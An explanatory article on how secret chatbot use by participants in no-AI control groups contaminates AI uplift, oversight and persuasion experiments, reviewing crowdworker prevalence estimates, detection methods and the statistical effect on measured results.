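# Secret chatbot use by participants in no-AI control groups

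## What is a no-AI control group, and what counts as contamination?

Researchers who want to know what artificial intelligence (AI) does for people often run an experiment with two groups. One group, called the treatment arm, is allowed to use an AI system, usually a conversational product (a chatbot) such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. The other group, called the control arm, does the same work without AI. The researchers attribute the difference between the two groups' results to the AI.

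That reading holds only if control participants don't use AI. A control participant who works at home can open a chatbot in another browser tab, paste in the task and submit the reply, and the researchers may never find out. Contamination is the use of a chatbot by control participants themselves, against the study's rules. It makes the two arms more alike than the researchers believe, so it tends to shrink the measured effect.

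### What the control arm is for

Suppose a public library wants to find out whether a chatbot helps people write better job applications. It could give 200 job seekers access to a chatbot and ask recruiters to grade their letters. If the average grade was 7 out of 10, the library would not know whether the chatbot had helped, because the same people might have earned a 7 without it. Comparing visitors who like chatbots with visitors who avoid them would not help much either. Those who like chatbots may be younger or more eager for the job, and either difference could raise their grades.

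The usual solution is to assign people at random. The library tosses a coin to decide whether each job seeker writes a letter with or without the chatbot. With enough people, this spreads age, schooling, eagerness and even traits that nobody thought of measuring about evenly across the two groups. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, called the randomised trial the ideal design because it copes with both known and unknown confounding factors, which are outside influences that could be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. The control group's grades then show roughly what the chatbot group would have achieved without the chatbot.

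The library can now compare the average grade of everyone who drew heads with the average grade of everyone who drew tails. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they actually did. Someone who drew heads still counts in the chatbot group even if they never opened the chatbot, and someone who drew tails still counts in the control group even if they used ChatGPT at home. People who ignore a tool they are offered, or use a forbidden one, probably differ from the rest in ways related to their grades, so moving or dropping them would bring back the differences that the coin toss had evened out.

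The intention-to-treat effect answers a narrower question than readers often assume. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it measures what happens when people are offered access to AI, including those who use it only partly or not at all, and it suits decisions about introducing AI on a large scale. That may be what the library wants to know. But if many control participants secretly used a chatbot, the figure still correctly compares inviting people to use AI with asking them not to, but it no longer compares AI with no AI.

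Participants in a "no-AI" control group may still have other tools. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 practitioners, found that some experimenters restrict the control arm to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A trial of Copilot against ordinary programming software therefore measures its advantage over autocomplete, and readers who assume the control group used a bare text editor will misjudge the result.

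### Three kinds of study that depend on it

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, quote a definition that compares AI access with "status quo tools" such as internet search. Many of these experiments test for benefits. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), for example, reviews trials of coding assistants and of ambient scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. Other experiments test for danger, such as whether a chatbot would bring a novice closer to making a biological weapon. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews, seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 participants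 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

The name is slightly misleading, since access to AI does not always improve performance. How people use the results matters more for contamination. Contamination may make a helpful tool look less useful than it is in a productivity trial, or a dangerous model look harmless in a misuse trial. AI companies and governments draw on misuse trials when they decide what is safe to release.

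An oversight experiment tests whether a method helps people judge the output of a more knowledgeable AI system. Researchers might show participants an AI system's answer to a physics question far beyond their schooling and ask whether it is right. Some participants also read a debate between two AI models about the answer, while others decide alone. The performance of those who decide alone is the unassisted baseline, and the debate is useful only if it raises performance above that level. The chatbot that participants might secretly use is usually not what the experiment is testing. Someone in the baseline group who consults ChatGPT never sees the debate but does get another form of help, which raises the baseline if it is any good.

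In persuasion experiments that compare AI with human persuaders, the people who must work without AI are the persuaders, not the audience. The audience reads or discusses arguments, some from a language model and some from a person, and researchers measure how far opinions move. The human persuaders may be crowdworkers, who do small online tasks or studies for pay through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. If a crowdworker lets a chatbot write the "human" argument, the experiment compares AI with a mixture of people and AI, even if the audience follows every instruction.

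### Contamination and what resembles it

Control participants can get AI help without using a chatbot themselves. Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which control participants directly access the restricted AI tools "or comparable systems", from spillover, in which exposure to AI spreads indirectly through conversation, shared strategies or joint work. A job seeker in the library's control arm who opens Claude at home contaminates the trial. If she instead borrows phrases from a friend whose letter the library's chatbot had polished, that is spillover, and she may not know that AI was involved.

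The words about comparable systems matter because any capable chatbot can contaminate a control group, not only the product under test. A control participant who pays for a better chatbot than the researchers supply could outperform the treatment arm.

Contamination and spillover sometimes overlap. One example in the *Principles and Guidelines* is control participants who learn about an AI tool from colleagues in the treatment arm and begin to use it informally. This is contamination because the control participants use the tool themselves, even though they heard about it from others. A treated employee who gives AI-generated templates to untreated teammates causes spillover.

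Medical researchers often use "contamination" more loosely. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a school trial of a lesson and text messages about toothbrushing. The investigators worried that control pupils might hear classmates discussing the messages and look for something similar. They counted this as contamination, along with a school accidentally giving the lesson to the wrong year group. *Contamination in complex healthcare trials* likewise uses a definition in which control participants receive the treatment "inadvertently", whereas participants who paste a task into a chatbot after agreeing not to usually do so deliberately.

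Search engines raise a different problem because many now show an AI-written summary above the links. If the library allowed its control group to search the web, a job seeker who reads the summary has broken no rule. Any fault lies in how the researchers defined the control condition, since "internet only" no longer means "without AI". They have to decide whether these summaries count among the ordinary tools they want to compare the chatbot with. A library that wants to know what its chatbot would add to visitors' present habits should probably allow the summaries, but a researcher who wants to know how people perform with no AI at all has to exclude them.

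Some people in the treatment arm don't use the AI, or use it for only a fraction of the work. This also brings the arms closer together, so researchers can't tell from a small measured effect alone whether treatment participants left the AI unused or control participants secretly used one. Researchers normally supply the treatment tool and can log its use, but they have no such record of a control participant's private account. Non-use in the treatment arm is also informative about the tool, because some of the library's future visitors will ignore the chatbot too, and a fair forecast of the offer's effect should include them.

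### Why a chatbot is harder to withhold than a drug

No-AI control groups are usually compared with control groups in clinical trials. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be "much more salient" in uplift studies, especially where the control group is allowed to use the internet. The expert noted that patients who do not receive an experimental drug in a trial will probably have no way to get it. Basic chatbots are free and require no prescription, and participants in an online study can open one on the same computer that displays the task. The *Principles and Guidelines* therefore treat contamination as likely in online studies. They add that the temptation can grow partway through a trial, when a company releases a major update and control participants begin to try the public version.

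Drug trials also use placebos, dummy treatments that look like the real one. Patients who cannot tell whether they are getting the drug have less reason to seek it elsewhere. Nothing comparable can hide the absence of a chatbot. As Paskov and colleagues explain, people interact with AI openly, in conversation, and as a central part of the task, so researchers often cannot keep participants from knowing which arm they are in. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend giving the control arm the same screen layout with the AI features switched off. This removes differences in interface design, but participants still know that they don't have AI.

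That knowledge can change behaviour even among people who obey the rules. Some control participants get discouraged and try less hard, which exaggerates the benefit of AI. Others work harder to prove that they can keep up, which hides part of the benefit. Secret chatbot use is another possible response, and to an observer it may look much like extra effort.

Medical trials face the same problem to a lesser degree. Control patients learn about the possible benefits of a new treatment from the trial information, and *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* describes it as unsurprising that some of them seek out the treatment. Some trial protocols even permit a switch, for example when the disease gets worse. Health economists then have difficulty comparing the treatment with a world in which it is unavailable, because the control arm no longer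 represents that world. Researchers who study AI misuse need the same comparison, but they have less control over who gets the treatment when the chatbot is public. Paskov and colleagues write that interference between the arms also occurred in earlier trials, but that the standard remedies no longer suffice. They add that longer and more realistic studies are at greater risk, while short, tightly controlled ones reveal less about how people really use AI.

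### The problem before chatbots

Trial methodologists had clearly described contamination two decades before ChatGPT. Torgerson gave the example of a diet trial in which people in the control group learn about the experimental diet and adopt it. This lowers the estimate of the diet's benefit, and the investigators may reject an effective treatment as useless. His paper examined a popular remedy, cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups such as clinics or schools to one arm so that treated and untreated people mix less. He thought researchers used it too readily and could often recruit more participants instead. Cluster randomisation has an additional weakness against public chatbots, because control participants can find one without contact with a treated participant.

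The first evaluation of *Sesame Street*, the American children's programme that went on air in 1969, is a closer parallel from education. As Kearney and Levine (2015) recount in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, the Educational Testing Service randomly assigned disadvantaged children to two groups and encouraged one of them to watch. The design failed because so many children in both groups watched the programme, which was free, popular and available at home. This was not contamination in the strict sense, because the control families had broken no rule. For the second year, the evaluators went to Winston-Salem and Los Angeles, where many poor households could not receive the programme, and gave the treatment families cable television or a converter for their sets. This time the groups differed in what they could watch, and the evaluators found a clear gain in the children's vocabulary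 scores.

Researchers knew about contamination but often didn't measure it. In *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues (2007) searched the health education literature and found few relevant studies that had quantified contamination. They urged future trialists to make reporting its extent a priority.

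## How often do online participants use chatbots without saying so?

Estimates of undisclosed chatbot use among online participants range from under 10% to more than 80%, depending heavily on the platform, the task and what researchers count as a sign of use. In the summer of 2023, about a third of crowdworkers seem to have used a chatbot for a short summarising job. Studies that recorded what participants typed and pasted in ordinary Prolific surveys in 2025 found rates of 8 or 9%. The highest estimate comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the data have become so poor that chatbot use is hard to distinguish from other carelessness.

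### Summaries on Mechanical Turk, June 2023

The earliest of these measurements dates from around 1 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in about 100 words. They paid one dollar per summary, which they guessed would take four minutes to write. They took the task from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people pass it on, and chose it partly because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. The instructions did not mention AI. The team collected 48 summaries from 44 workers and had 46 after removing duplicates.

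The researchers needed a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to find the machine-written summaries. Commercial detectors did badly on this material. GPTZero, one of the best known, recognised only six of ten summaries that the team had made with ChatGPT. The team therefore trained its own classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries and on human texts that included 128 summaries from the 2019 study. Those summaries predated ChatGPT, so the researchers could be sure that people had written them. The classifier was right 99% of the time on texts held back from training, and 97% of the time on summaries of abstracts not used in training.

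The classifier assigns each summary a probability of being machine-written, and the researchers choose the threshold above which a summary counts as machine-written. At a threshold of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted. At 98%, 15 did (33%). The published estimate of 33 to 46% reflects only the choice of threshold and leaves out the uncertainty from the small sample. The 95% confidence intervals, which include that uncertainty, are 20 to 45% for the stricter threshold and 31 to 61% for the looser one.

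The researchers' task page also recorded every keystroke, copy and paste. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, since many workers copied passages from the abstract to rework them. The researchers therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each of these 41 summaries shared with its abstract. In 13 cases it was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so the pasted text had probably come from somewhere else. The classifier, at its stricter setting, marked 10 of those 13 as machine-written and none of the five summaries that workers typed entirely in the box.

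The two kinds of evidence agree well, even though the classifier had no access to the keystrokes. But five typed summaries is a very small sample, and a worker could have retyped a chatbot's reply. The researchers never learned for certain what any worker had done.

### A larger sample on Prolific

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on 3 July 2023 with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. The team was larger this time, and two of the six authors worked for Prolific. The instructions again did not mention AI. The team retrained the classifier on summaries from both ChatGPT and the newer GPT-4.

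Three methods gave similar estimates of the share of machine-written summaries. Counting every summary rated more than 50% likely to be machine-written gave 33.3%. Averaging the probabilities, after adjusting them to better match the classifier's actual accuracy, gave 35.2%. Correcting the simple count for the classifier's known error rates gave 35.4%. The confidence intervals together span roughly 26 to 43%. The classifier again marked summaries with pasted text as machine-written more often than the others (55% against 9%).

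Two headline figures circulate for this study. The abstract of the 2023 preprint gives "around 30%", while two of the three estimates in the 2025 journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, are about 35%. The body of the preprint already contains the same three estimates (33.3, 35.2 and 35.4%), so the result did not change and the abstract's figure is just a looser summary. It may also reflect other results in the preprint. GPTZero flagged 28.5% of the same summaries, and the second experiment, on prevention, produced an estimate of 27.6% for workers under no restrictions. The abstract also reports that countermeasures cut use by about half, which only the second experiment could show, so "around 30%" may have been meant as a round number for both experiments.

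The journal version also gives the sample as 161 people in one place and 168 in another. The larger number fits the results, since 56 of 168 people is 33.3%.

### How to correct a share for the classifier's mistakes

The third estimate, 35.4%, relies on a piece of arithmetic that applies to any imperfect test. A classifier makes two kinds of error. It misses some people who used a chatbot, and it flags some who did not. Sensitivity is the proportion of real users it flags, and the false positive rate is the proportion of non-users it flags by mistake. The share of the whole sample that it flags is then:

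flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 workers used a chatbot, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 270 of the 300 users and 35 of the 700 non-users, for a total of 305 people, or 30.5%. A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can calculate the true share from the flagged share: (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.255 / 0.85 = 0.30, or 30%.

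The correction is small here because the 30 missed users and the 35 false alarms almost cancel out. When chatbot use is rare, false alarms far outnumber missed users. If the same classifier flagged 8% of a sample, the formula would give a true share of about 3.5%, and more than half of the flagged people would not have used a chatbot. If it flagged 4%, the formula would give a negative number, which means that chance or a wrong assumption about the error rates has distorted the estimate. False alarms alone are therefore unlikely to explain a flagged share of a third, but they could explain most or all of a share of a few per cent unless the false positive rate is very low.

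In the Prolific study, the correction raised the estimate from 33.3% to 35.4% because the classifier's estimated misses outnumbered its estimated false alarms. The researchers calculated those error rates from texts they had labelled themselves, and all the machine-written texts came from OpenAI's models. Workers who used another company's chatbot or rewrote its reply may have been harder to detect. If so, the classifier's sensitivity was lower than estimated and the true share of chatbot users was higher. The correction also applies only to the group's overall share, so it can't be used to identify which of the flagged people used a chatbot.

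### Newer figures from surveys

Some later researchers studied surveys instead of summaries and asked participants directly about their LLM use. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of their respondents reported using LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Xu works, the researchers surveyed around 800 Prolific users and promised them that admitting to LLM use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About two-thirds said they had never used LLMs this way and, according to the news site TechRound, about a quarter said they sometimes did.

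This 34% measures something different from the 2023 estimates, so it does not confirm them. The classifiers measured use in one task, whereas Zhang and her colleagues asked about all the surveys a person had ever taken. Frequent participants have many opportunities to use a chatbot, and 40% of the sample had completed seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. The 34% includes anyone who had asked ChatGPT for help once, months earlier. The proportion who use a chatbot in any particular survey is presumably lower.

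People are also less forthcoming about using AI in the survey they have just finished. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran several versions of a survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They recorded copying and pasting, and at the end they asked participants whether they had used AI, telling them the answer would not affect payment. None of the 150 Prolific participants said yes, although the pasting records suggested that five of them had. In the Prolific team's second experiment of 2023, only 11 of 31 workers who had left strong traces of ChatGPT admitted using it.

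Xu and Malkin counted participants as suspected AI users if they copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. In the basic five-minute survey on Prolific, four of 50 participants (8%) met at least one of these criteria. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19%.

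A larger study that also used keystrokes found almost the same rate. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed three Prolific studies with 928 participants, run between May and July 2025. A script flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked each flagged answer against its keystrokes by hand to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% had submitted something they apparently hadn't typed themselves, despite the researchers' steps to deter cheating. The method doesn't identify the source of the text, so the 9% may include people who got help from another person.

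The difference between these two results, a third in 2023 and under a tenth in 2025, doesn't show that chatbot use fell, because the tasks were different. It is much more tempting to use a chatbot for a 100-word summary of a medical abstract than for a sentence or two about drones. Keystroke records also miss anyone who reads a chatbot's reply on a phone and types it in.

Other counts of written answers were much higher. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) reported a significant rise in AI-generated answers in studies after 2022. Xu and Malkin give that paper's estimate as roughly 30% of open-ended answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 45% of participants copied or pasted text. Xu and Malkin treat that as an upper limit, because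 people copy and paste for other reasons. In their own data, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, while their stricter rules flagged 23%, nearly all of them on Mechanical Turk.

The number of researchers who notice chatbot use is a poor guide to how common it is. In a survey of researchers, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers reported seeing LLM-generated ones. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Some of the researchers who reported none may have designed studies that discouraged chatbot use, but some probably failed to recognise it or never looked.

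### The special case of Mechanical Turk

The same drone survey flagged 41 of 49 participants (83.7%) on Mechanical Turk, compared with 8% on Prolific. Both groups lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98% for their earlier work. The Mechanical Turk figure is by far the highest estimate in the literature described here and is probably a poor guide to how people behave elsewhere.

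Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none of their Prolific participants did. One person or a coordinated group may have been running several accounts. Kay (2025) gave participants 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". For most pairs, people on Prolific and on Connect, another recruitment platform, who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with its opposite. On Mechanical Turk, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite for more than 96% of the pairs. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants were evidently not reading the questions.

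Their reports of AI use are suspect for the same reason. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% of Xu and Malkin's participants said they had used AI, but the researchers suspect that some of them were clicking at random. The pasting records are harder to dismiss, since pasted text has to come from somewhere. But the 83.7% figure comes from a pool in which much of the work may be organised fraud, so a researcher who recruits employees or students for an uplift study should expect a much lower rate.

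### Programs that take the survey themselves

The platforms' own figures mostly concern AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can operate a browser and fill in a survey on their own. A participant who uses an agent goes further than one who asks a chatbot for help, because the researchers get no human answer at all.

Andrew Gordon of Prolific led the largest of these studies, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint posted in April 2026. His team recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and checked each response with Prolific's own tool. The tool detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Even the detected responses looked more like simple scripted bots, which existed long before ChatGPT, than AI agents.

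Prolific has an obvious interest in this result. The company funded the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), and two of the authors are its employees. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that chatbots could get through online surveys, declined to take part. He told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify the claims because Prolific had not opened its tool to outside researchers. In testing, the tool correctly recognised all 125 surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people. Even with no false alarms in 124 surveys, its false positive rate could be about 2%, so detection rates of 1% or less could come entirely from false positives.

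Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6 and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. If the tests caught every agent, the correction formula would put the share of agents between about 4 and 40%. This assumes that real people fail as rarely online as in person. Careless online participants may well fail more often, in which case the formula overstates the number of agents.

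The dispute matters less for the study of contamination than it may seem. Prolific itself describes human participants who use ChatGPT or similar tools on open-ended questions as "one of the biggest threats today", ahead of bots and agents. Gordon's team also found evidence of this in its data, mainly on open-ended or difficult questions.

### Do the figures carry over to other tasks?

Most of these estimates concern written answers, whereas many other experiments collect ratings, choices or judgements. The summarising task is an extreme case, chosen because chatbots do it so easily, and the paper warned that the result might not apply to tasks less suited to them. The task is still a sensible comparison for uplift studies that ask people to write a report or a plan.

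The usual measurement fails for multiple-choice questions, because a participant can read the chatbot's answer and click on it without pasting anything. In their journal article, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and their co-authors predicted that crowdworkers would soon use LLMs for such questions if they were not already doing so. The technology can already do this. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's agent Operator complete a survey 100 times in the spring of 2025. It handled single-choice questions, multiple-choice questions, sliders and rankings, and had trouble mainly with very long grids and with requests for signatures or recordings. The experiment tested only the agent's abilities and involved no real participants.

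Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph that participants had just read. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tried them, but only 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin infer that some people let a chatbot write their open-ended answers and then clicked carelessly through the rest themselves. This is plausible but far from settled, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the other participants came from Prolific. The difference in accuracy may have more to do with the platform than with chatbots.

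In the keystroke study of 928 people, by contrast, flagged participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, a very large gap. Chatbot users can evidently be the worst or the best performers in a sample, depending on who they are and what the task rewards.

Secret chatbot use is probably more likely in judgement tasks than in opinion surveys. Participants have nothing to gain from a better answer to a question about drones, but they have a good reason to ask for help if they must decide whether a solution to a hard physics problem is correct, perhaps with a bonus for accuracy. Gordon's finding about difficult questions fits this. Participants are also more likely to retype a chatbot's reply in these tasks. Xu and Malkin doubted that theirs would bother, because retyping would save no time, but a participant who wants a higher score doesn't need to save time. So the 8 or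 9% from surveys may understate secret use on difficult, well-rewarded tasks, although none of these studies measured it there.

Supervision should reduce undisclosed chatbot use. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, places text-rich online tasks at the highest risk and supervised or identity-checked studies at lower risk, and describes browser-based cognitive tests as an emerging concern. Xu and Malkin saw a hint of this effect in a pilot study of 88 student volunteers, whom they observed in person. Some habits common online, such as browsing other websites during the survey, did not occur. But the researchers do not report whether anyone in the pilot's no-LLM group used an LLM anyway.

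None of the workers in these studies belonged to the no-AI arm of an uplift study. In the two 2023 measurements, nobody had forbidden chatbots. Control participants have agreed to abstain, which should reduce secret use, and the Prolific team's second experiment did find less use, though still some, among workers asked not to use LLMs. But knowing that the other arm has a chatbot may make control participants more likely to use one secretly.

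The keystroke study's 9% is probably the closest available comparison for an unsupervised online control group, because its participants faced measures against cheating. A researcher planning a trial could start by assuming that 9% of the control group will use chatbots, or one third as a pessimistic assumption for writing tasks, but would still have to measure actual use in that group.

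## How does secret chatbot use change the measured effect?

Secret chatbot use normally makes AI look less useful than it is, because it raises the control arm's results towards those of the treatment arm. Statisticians call this attenuation, meaning that the measured effect shrinks towards zero. If 30% of control participants secretly use a chatbot that helps everyone equally, the trial measures only 70% of the true effect and needs more than twice as many participants to detect it reliably. The effect can shrink much further if the secret users are the people who gain most, and in unusual cases a helpful tool can look harmful.

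### The basic calculation

Take a task that 10% of people complete without AI and 30% complete with it. Using AI therefore raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Call this effect T, and assume for now that it is the same for everyone. Let a be the share of the treatment arm that uses AI and c the share of the control arm that does. Then:

success in the treatment arm = 10% + a × T

success in the control arm = 10% + c × T

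measured difference = (a − c) × T

If everyone follows the rules, a is 1 and c is 0, and the trial measures the full 20-point effect. If 30% of control participants secretly use a chatbot, the control arm's success rate rises to 10% + 0.3 × 20 = 16%, and the difference falls to 14 points. The risk ratio, which is the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's, falls from 3 to about 1.9.

Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, derive the same result for medical trials. If a share w of the control arm gets the treatment, the measured effect is (1 − w) times the true effect. They also allow for partial contamination, where a share p of the control arm gets only a fraction f of the treatment, and w is p × f. This is useful for uplift studies that last several days, because control participants may turn to commercial AI tools "after hours", as McCaslin and colleagues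 point out. If 30% of them do and get half the usual benefit, w is 0.15, the control arm reaches 13%, and the measured difference is 17 points.

Non-use in the treatment arm shrinks the measured effect just as much as secret use in the control arm. If the true effect is 20 points, and 80% of the treatment arm uses the AI while 30% of the control arm secretly uses one, the measured difference is (0.8 − 0.3) × 20 = 10 points, half the true effect. If use is equally common in both arms, the difference is zero however powerful the AI is. The first *Sesame Street* evaluation failed for roughly this reason.

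Contamination of 30% is high by medical standards. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers mental health trials, found that typically about one in eight control participants had received the treatment. Torgerson cites a review of cancer trials in which an average of 18% of patients switched to the other treatment (range 10 to 36%). But 30% is close to the share of crowdworkers who seem to have used a chatbot to write summaries in 2023, so it is a reasonable pessimistic assumption for an unsupervised writing task.

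### Loss of statistical power

A smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from chance. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect a real effect. Researchers often aim for 80%, which in the example requires 59 people per arm at the usual 5% significance threshold. The total of 118 participants is close to the median of 110 in the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

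With 30% contamination, the same trial has only about 45% power, so the researchers would more often than not find no significant effect, even though the tool triples people's chances of success. They would need about 138 people per arm to get back to 80% power. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of secret use, including the 9% estimated from keystroke records for surveys on Prolific.

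| Control participants who secretly use AI | Success in control arm | Measured difference | Risk ratio | Power with 59 per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 | 80% | 59 |
| 9% | 11.8% | 18.2 points | 2.5 | 70% | 75 |
| 30% | 16% | 14 points | 1.9 | 45% | 138 |
| 50% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 | 24% | 291 |

The required sample grows so quickly because it depends on the square of the difference. Hemming and colleagues give the factor as 1 / (1 − w)², which is about 2.04 when w is 0.3. In a different example from Torgerson, the sample rises by about the same factor, from 116 to 236. In the example here, this factor alone would give about 120 people per arm. The rest of the increase, to 138, comes from the control arm's higher success rate, because a rate near 16% varies more from sample to sample than one near 10%. The formula leaves this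 out because it applies to continuous outcomes, such as test scores, that vary equally in both arms.

A stricter significance threshold further increases the required sample size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about what AI causes. At 0.5%, the uncontaminated trial needs about 100 people per arm and the contaminated one about 234.

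Researchers who expect contamination can compensate by recruiting more people. Torgerson illustrated this with a trial of counselling for people at high risk of heart disease. The trial assigned people in clusters, so it needed 2,000 participants to detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%, compared with 1,282 if they had been randomly assigned as individuals. He calculated that 2,000 individually assigned participants would have been enough to detect a fall of 7 points instead of 9, which allows for contamination of up to 20%.

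Adding participants to the contaminated trial in the example would restore its power, but the expected difference would still be 14 points. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about contamination in general, and Torgerson acknowledged that a trial might find a statistically significant effect that looks too small to matter to patients. Similarly, a company could reject a writing assistant because a 14-point improvement did not justify its price, when a 20-point improvement would have.

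### When the secret users are not typical

We have assumed so far that everyone gains the same 20 points from AI, which is unlikely. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected people who had never used generative AI to gain little from it until they learned how to use it. If so, experienced users would gain the most. They are probably also the most likely to break a ban, because they already have accounts and are in the habit of using chatbots.

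Suppose that the 30% of participants who would secretly use a chatbot gain 40 points from AI, while everyone else gains about 11. The average gain is still 20 points. Random assignment puts both kinds of people in each arm, so the treatment arm still has a 30% success rate. In the control arm, 50% of the secret users and 10% of the others succeed, which makes the overall rate 22%. The measured difference is 8 points, while the simple formula gives 14.

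The experienced users have AI in both arms, so they contribute nothing to the difference. The 8-point difference is therefore the 11-point gain of the people who obeyed the ban, multiplied by their 70% share of the sample. Researchers who knew that exactly 30% of the control arm had cheated could divide 8 by 0.7 to correct for it, and would get 11 points. That would be correct for the people who obeyed the ban but far too low for the whole sample.

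The error can also go the other way, because secret users may gain less than average if they are in a hurry and paste in the first reply. If they gain only 5 points, the control arm reaches 11.5% and the trial still measures 18.5 of the 20 points. The rate of secret use alone therefore doesn't determine how much of the effect is lost.

Secret users may also have a different AI system from the treatment arm. The measured difference is then a × (gain from the supplied AI) − c × (gain from the secret AI). If the secret users have a better model with which 60% of them succeed, the control arm reaches 25% and the difference is only 5 points. Secret users are more likely to have a better model in long studies, because new models come out during the study and the supplied one may even get worse. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that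 a public model had begun to refuse more requests after an update. In a misuse study, however, the treatment arm might have a model without safeguards while the secret users have a public chatbot that refuses some of their questions. Contamination would then reduce the measured difference less, because the secret users would get only part of the benefit.

### When the bias does not run towards zero

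Attenuation is often treated as a safe error because its direction is predictable. Hemming and colleagues accept contaminated estimates on this basis, as a lower bound on the true effect, provided that contamination runs in only one direction and the trial has no other biases. The measured difference stays between zero and the true effect as long as AI has the same effect on everyone and is no more common in the control arm than in the treatment arm. Without these conditions, it can fall outside that range.

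The sign can reverse if the control arm gets more total benefit from AI than the treatment arm does. This could happen because more of the control arm uses AI. If only 40% of the treatment arm opens an unfamiliar tool while 50% of the control arm uses a favourite chatbot, the measured difference is (0.4 − 0.5) × 20 = −2 points, and a helpful technology looks slightly harmful. The sign could also reverse because the secret AI is much better than the supplied model. If everyone in the treatment arm used the supplied model and 30% of the control arm cheated, the secret users would have to succeed more than about 77% of the time, far above the 30% that people reach with the supplied model. If half of the control arm cheated, a success rate above 50% would be enough.

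Even if both arms have the same AI and everyone in the treatment arm uses it, secret use can reverse the sign of the measured effect when AI helps some people and hurts others. As in the example of the experienced users, the trial measures only the effect on people who obey the ban. If AI would worsen these people's results, perhaps because they don't know when to distrust it, the measured effect is negative even though the average effect may be positive.

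Secret chatbot use can also exaggerate the measured benefit of AI. Participants who carelessly copy a chatbot's answers may do worse than they would have done alone. If these participants' success rate falls from 10% to 5%, the control arm's overall rate falls to 8.5% and the measured difference rises to 21.5 points. This is plausible where participants care more about finishing than about doing well.

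In some studies AI makes performance worse. Contamination still biases the measured effect towards zero, so it hides part of the harm. If the numbers in the example are reversed, 30% of people succeed alone and 10% succeed with AI. When 30% of the control arm uses AI anyway, its success rate falls to 24%, and the measured loss is 14 percentage points instead of 20.

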